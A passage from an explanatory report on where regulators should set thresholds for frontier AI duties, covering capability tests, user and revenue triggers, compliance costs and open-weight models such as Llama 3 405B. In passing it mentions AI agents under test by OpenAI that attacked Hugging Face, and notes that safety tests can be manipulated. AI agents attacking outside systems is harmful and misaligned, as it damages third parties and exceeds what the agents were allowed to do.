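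This could catch a distilled model that a count of operations misses. But Vanschoren acknowledges that the safety tests are immature, cover only some risks and can be manipulated. The tests of general ability would be more useful for unforeseen risks, since an unusually high score is a reason to explore a model further. A regulator would still need an earlier signal to make a company protect its model during training, so these tests work better as a second step after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

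A trigger based on user numbers suits harms that depend on how widely a model is used, such as a drug shortage caused by hundreds of copies of one model. The EU's Digital Services Act already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach, and presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Neither threshold would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

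A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies, which is why the American state laws combine it with a compute threshold. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A new company with billions from investors and few customers could train a leading model and escape the heaviest duties.

### Compliance costs and open-weight developers

There is little public evidence on what the duties cost. Vanschoren calls the expense of extensive testing a significant barrier and suggests shared facilities, but gives no figures. OpenAI's 20% estimate for the computing power used in monitoring was part of its response to its own accident.

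The burden depends on a company's size. If specialists, outside testers and paperwork cost $4 million a year, that would be more than half the price of a training run at the EU threshold, but less than 1% of the $500 million in revenue at which the heavier American duties begin. The Code's recitals call for simplified compliance for smaller companies, which will matter more as training gets cheaper.

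Developers who publish their models' weights are not exempt from the EU's duties for systemic risk, as Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*. *Neu* reports that Austria's regulator puts Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that adapt such a model normally become providers themselves only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, here about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

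Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations would remove the presumption for Llama 3 405B. But nobody can recall published weights, and users may later find ways to make the models much more capable. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for such improvements with a safety buffer of about a factor of ten. Applying that buffer to the EU threshold for open-weight models alone would lower it to 10^24 operations, or about $700,000 of compute at their prices. Many of the newly covered developers would be universities and small companies, which are least able to pay for the tests.
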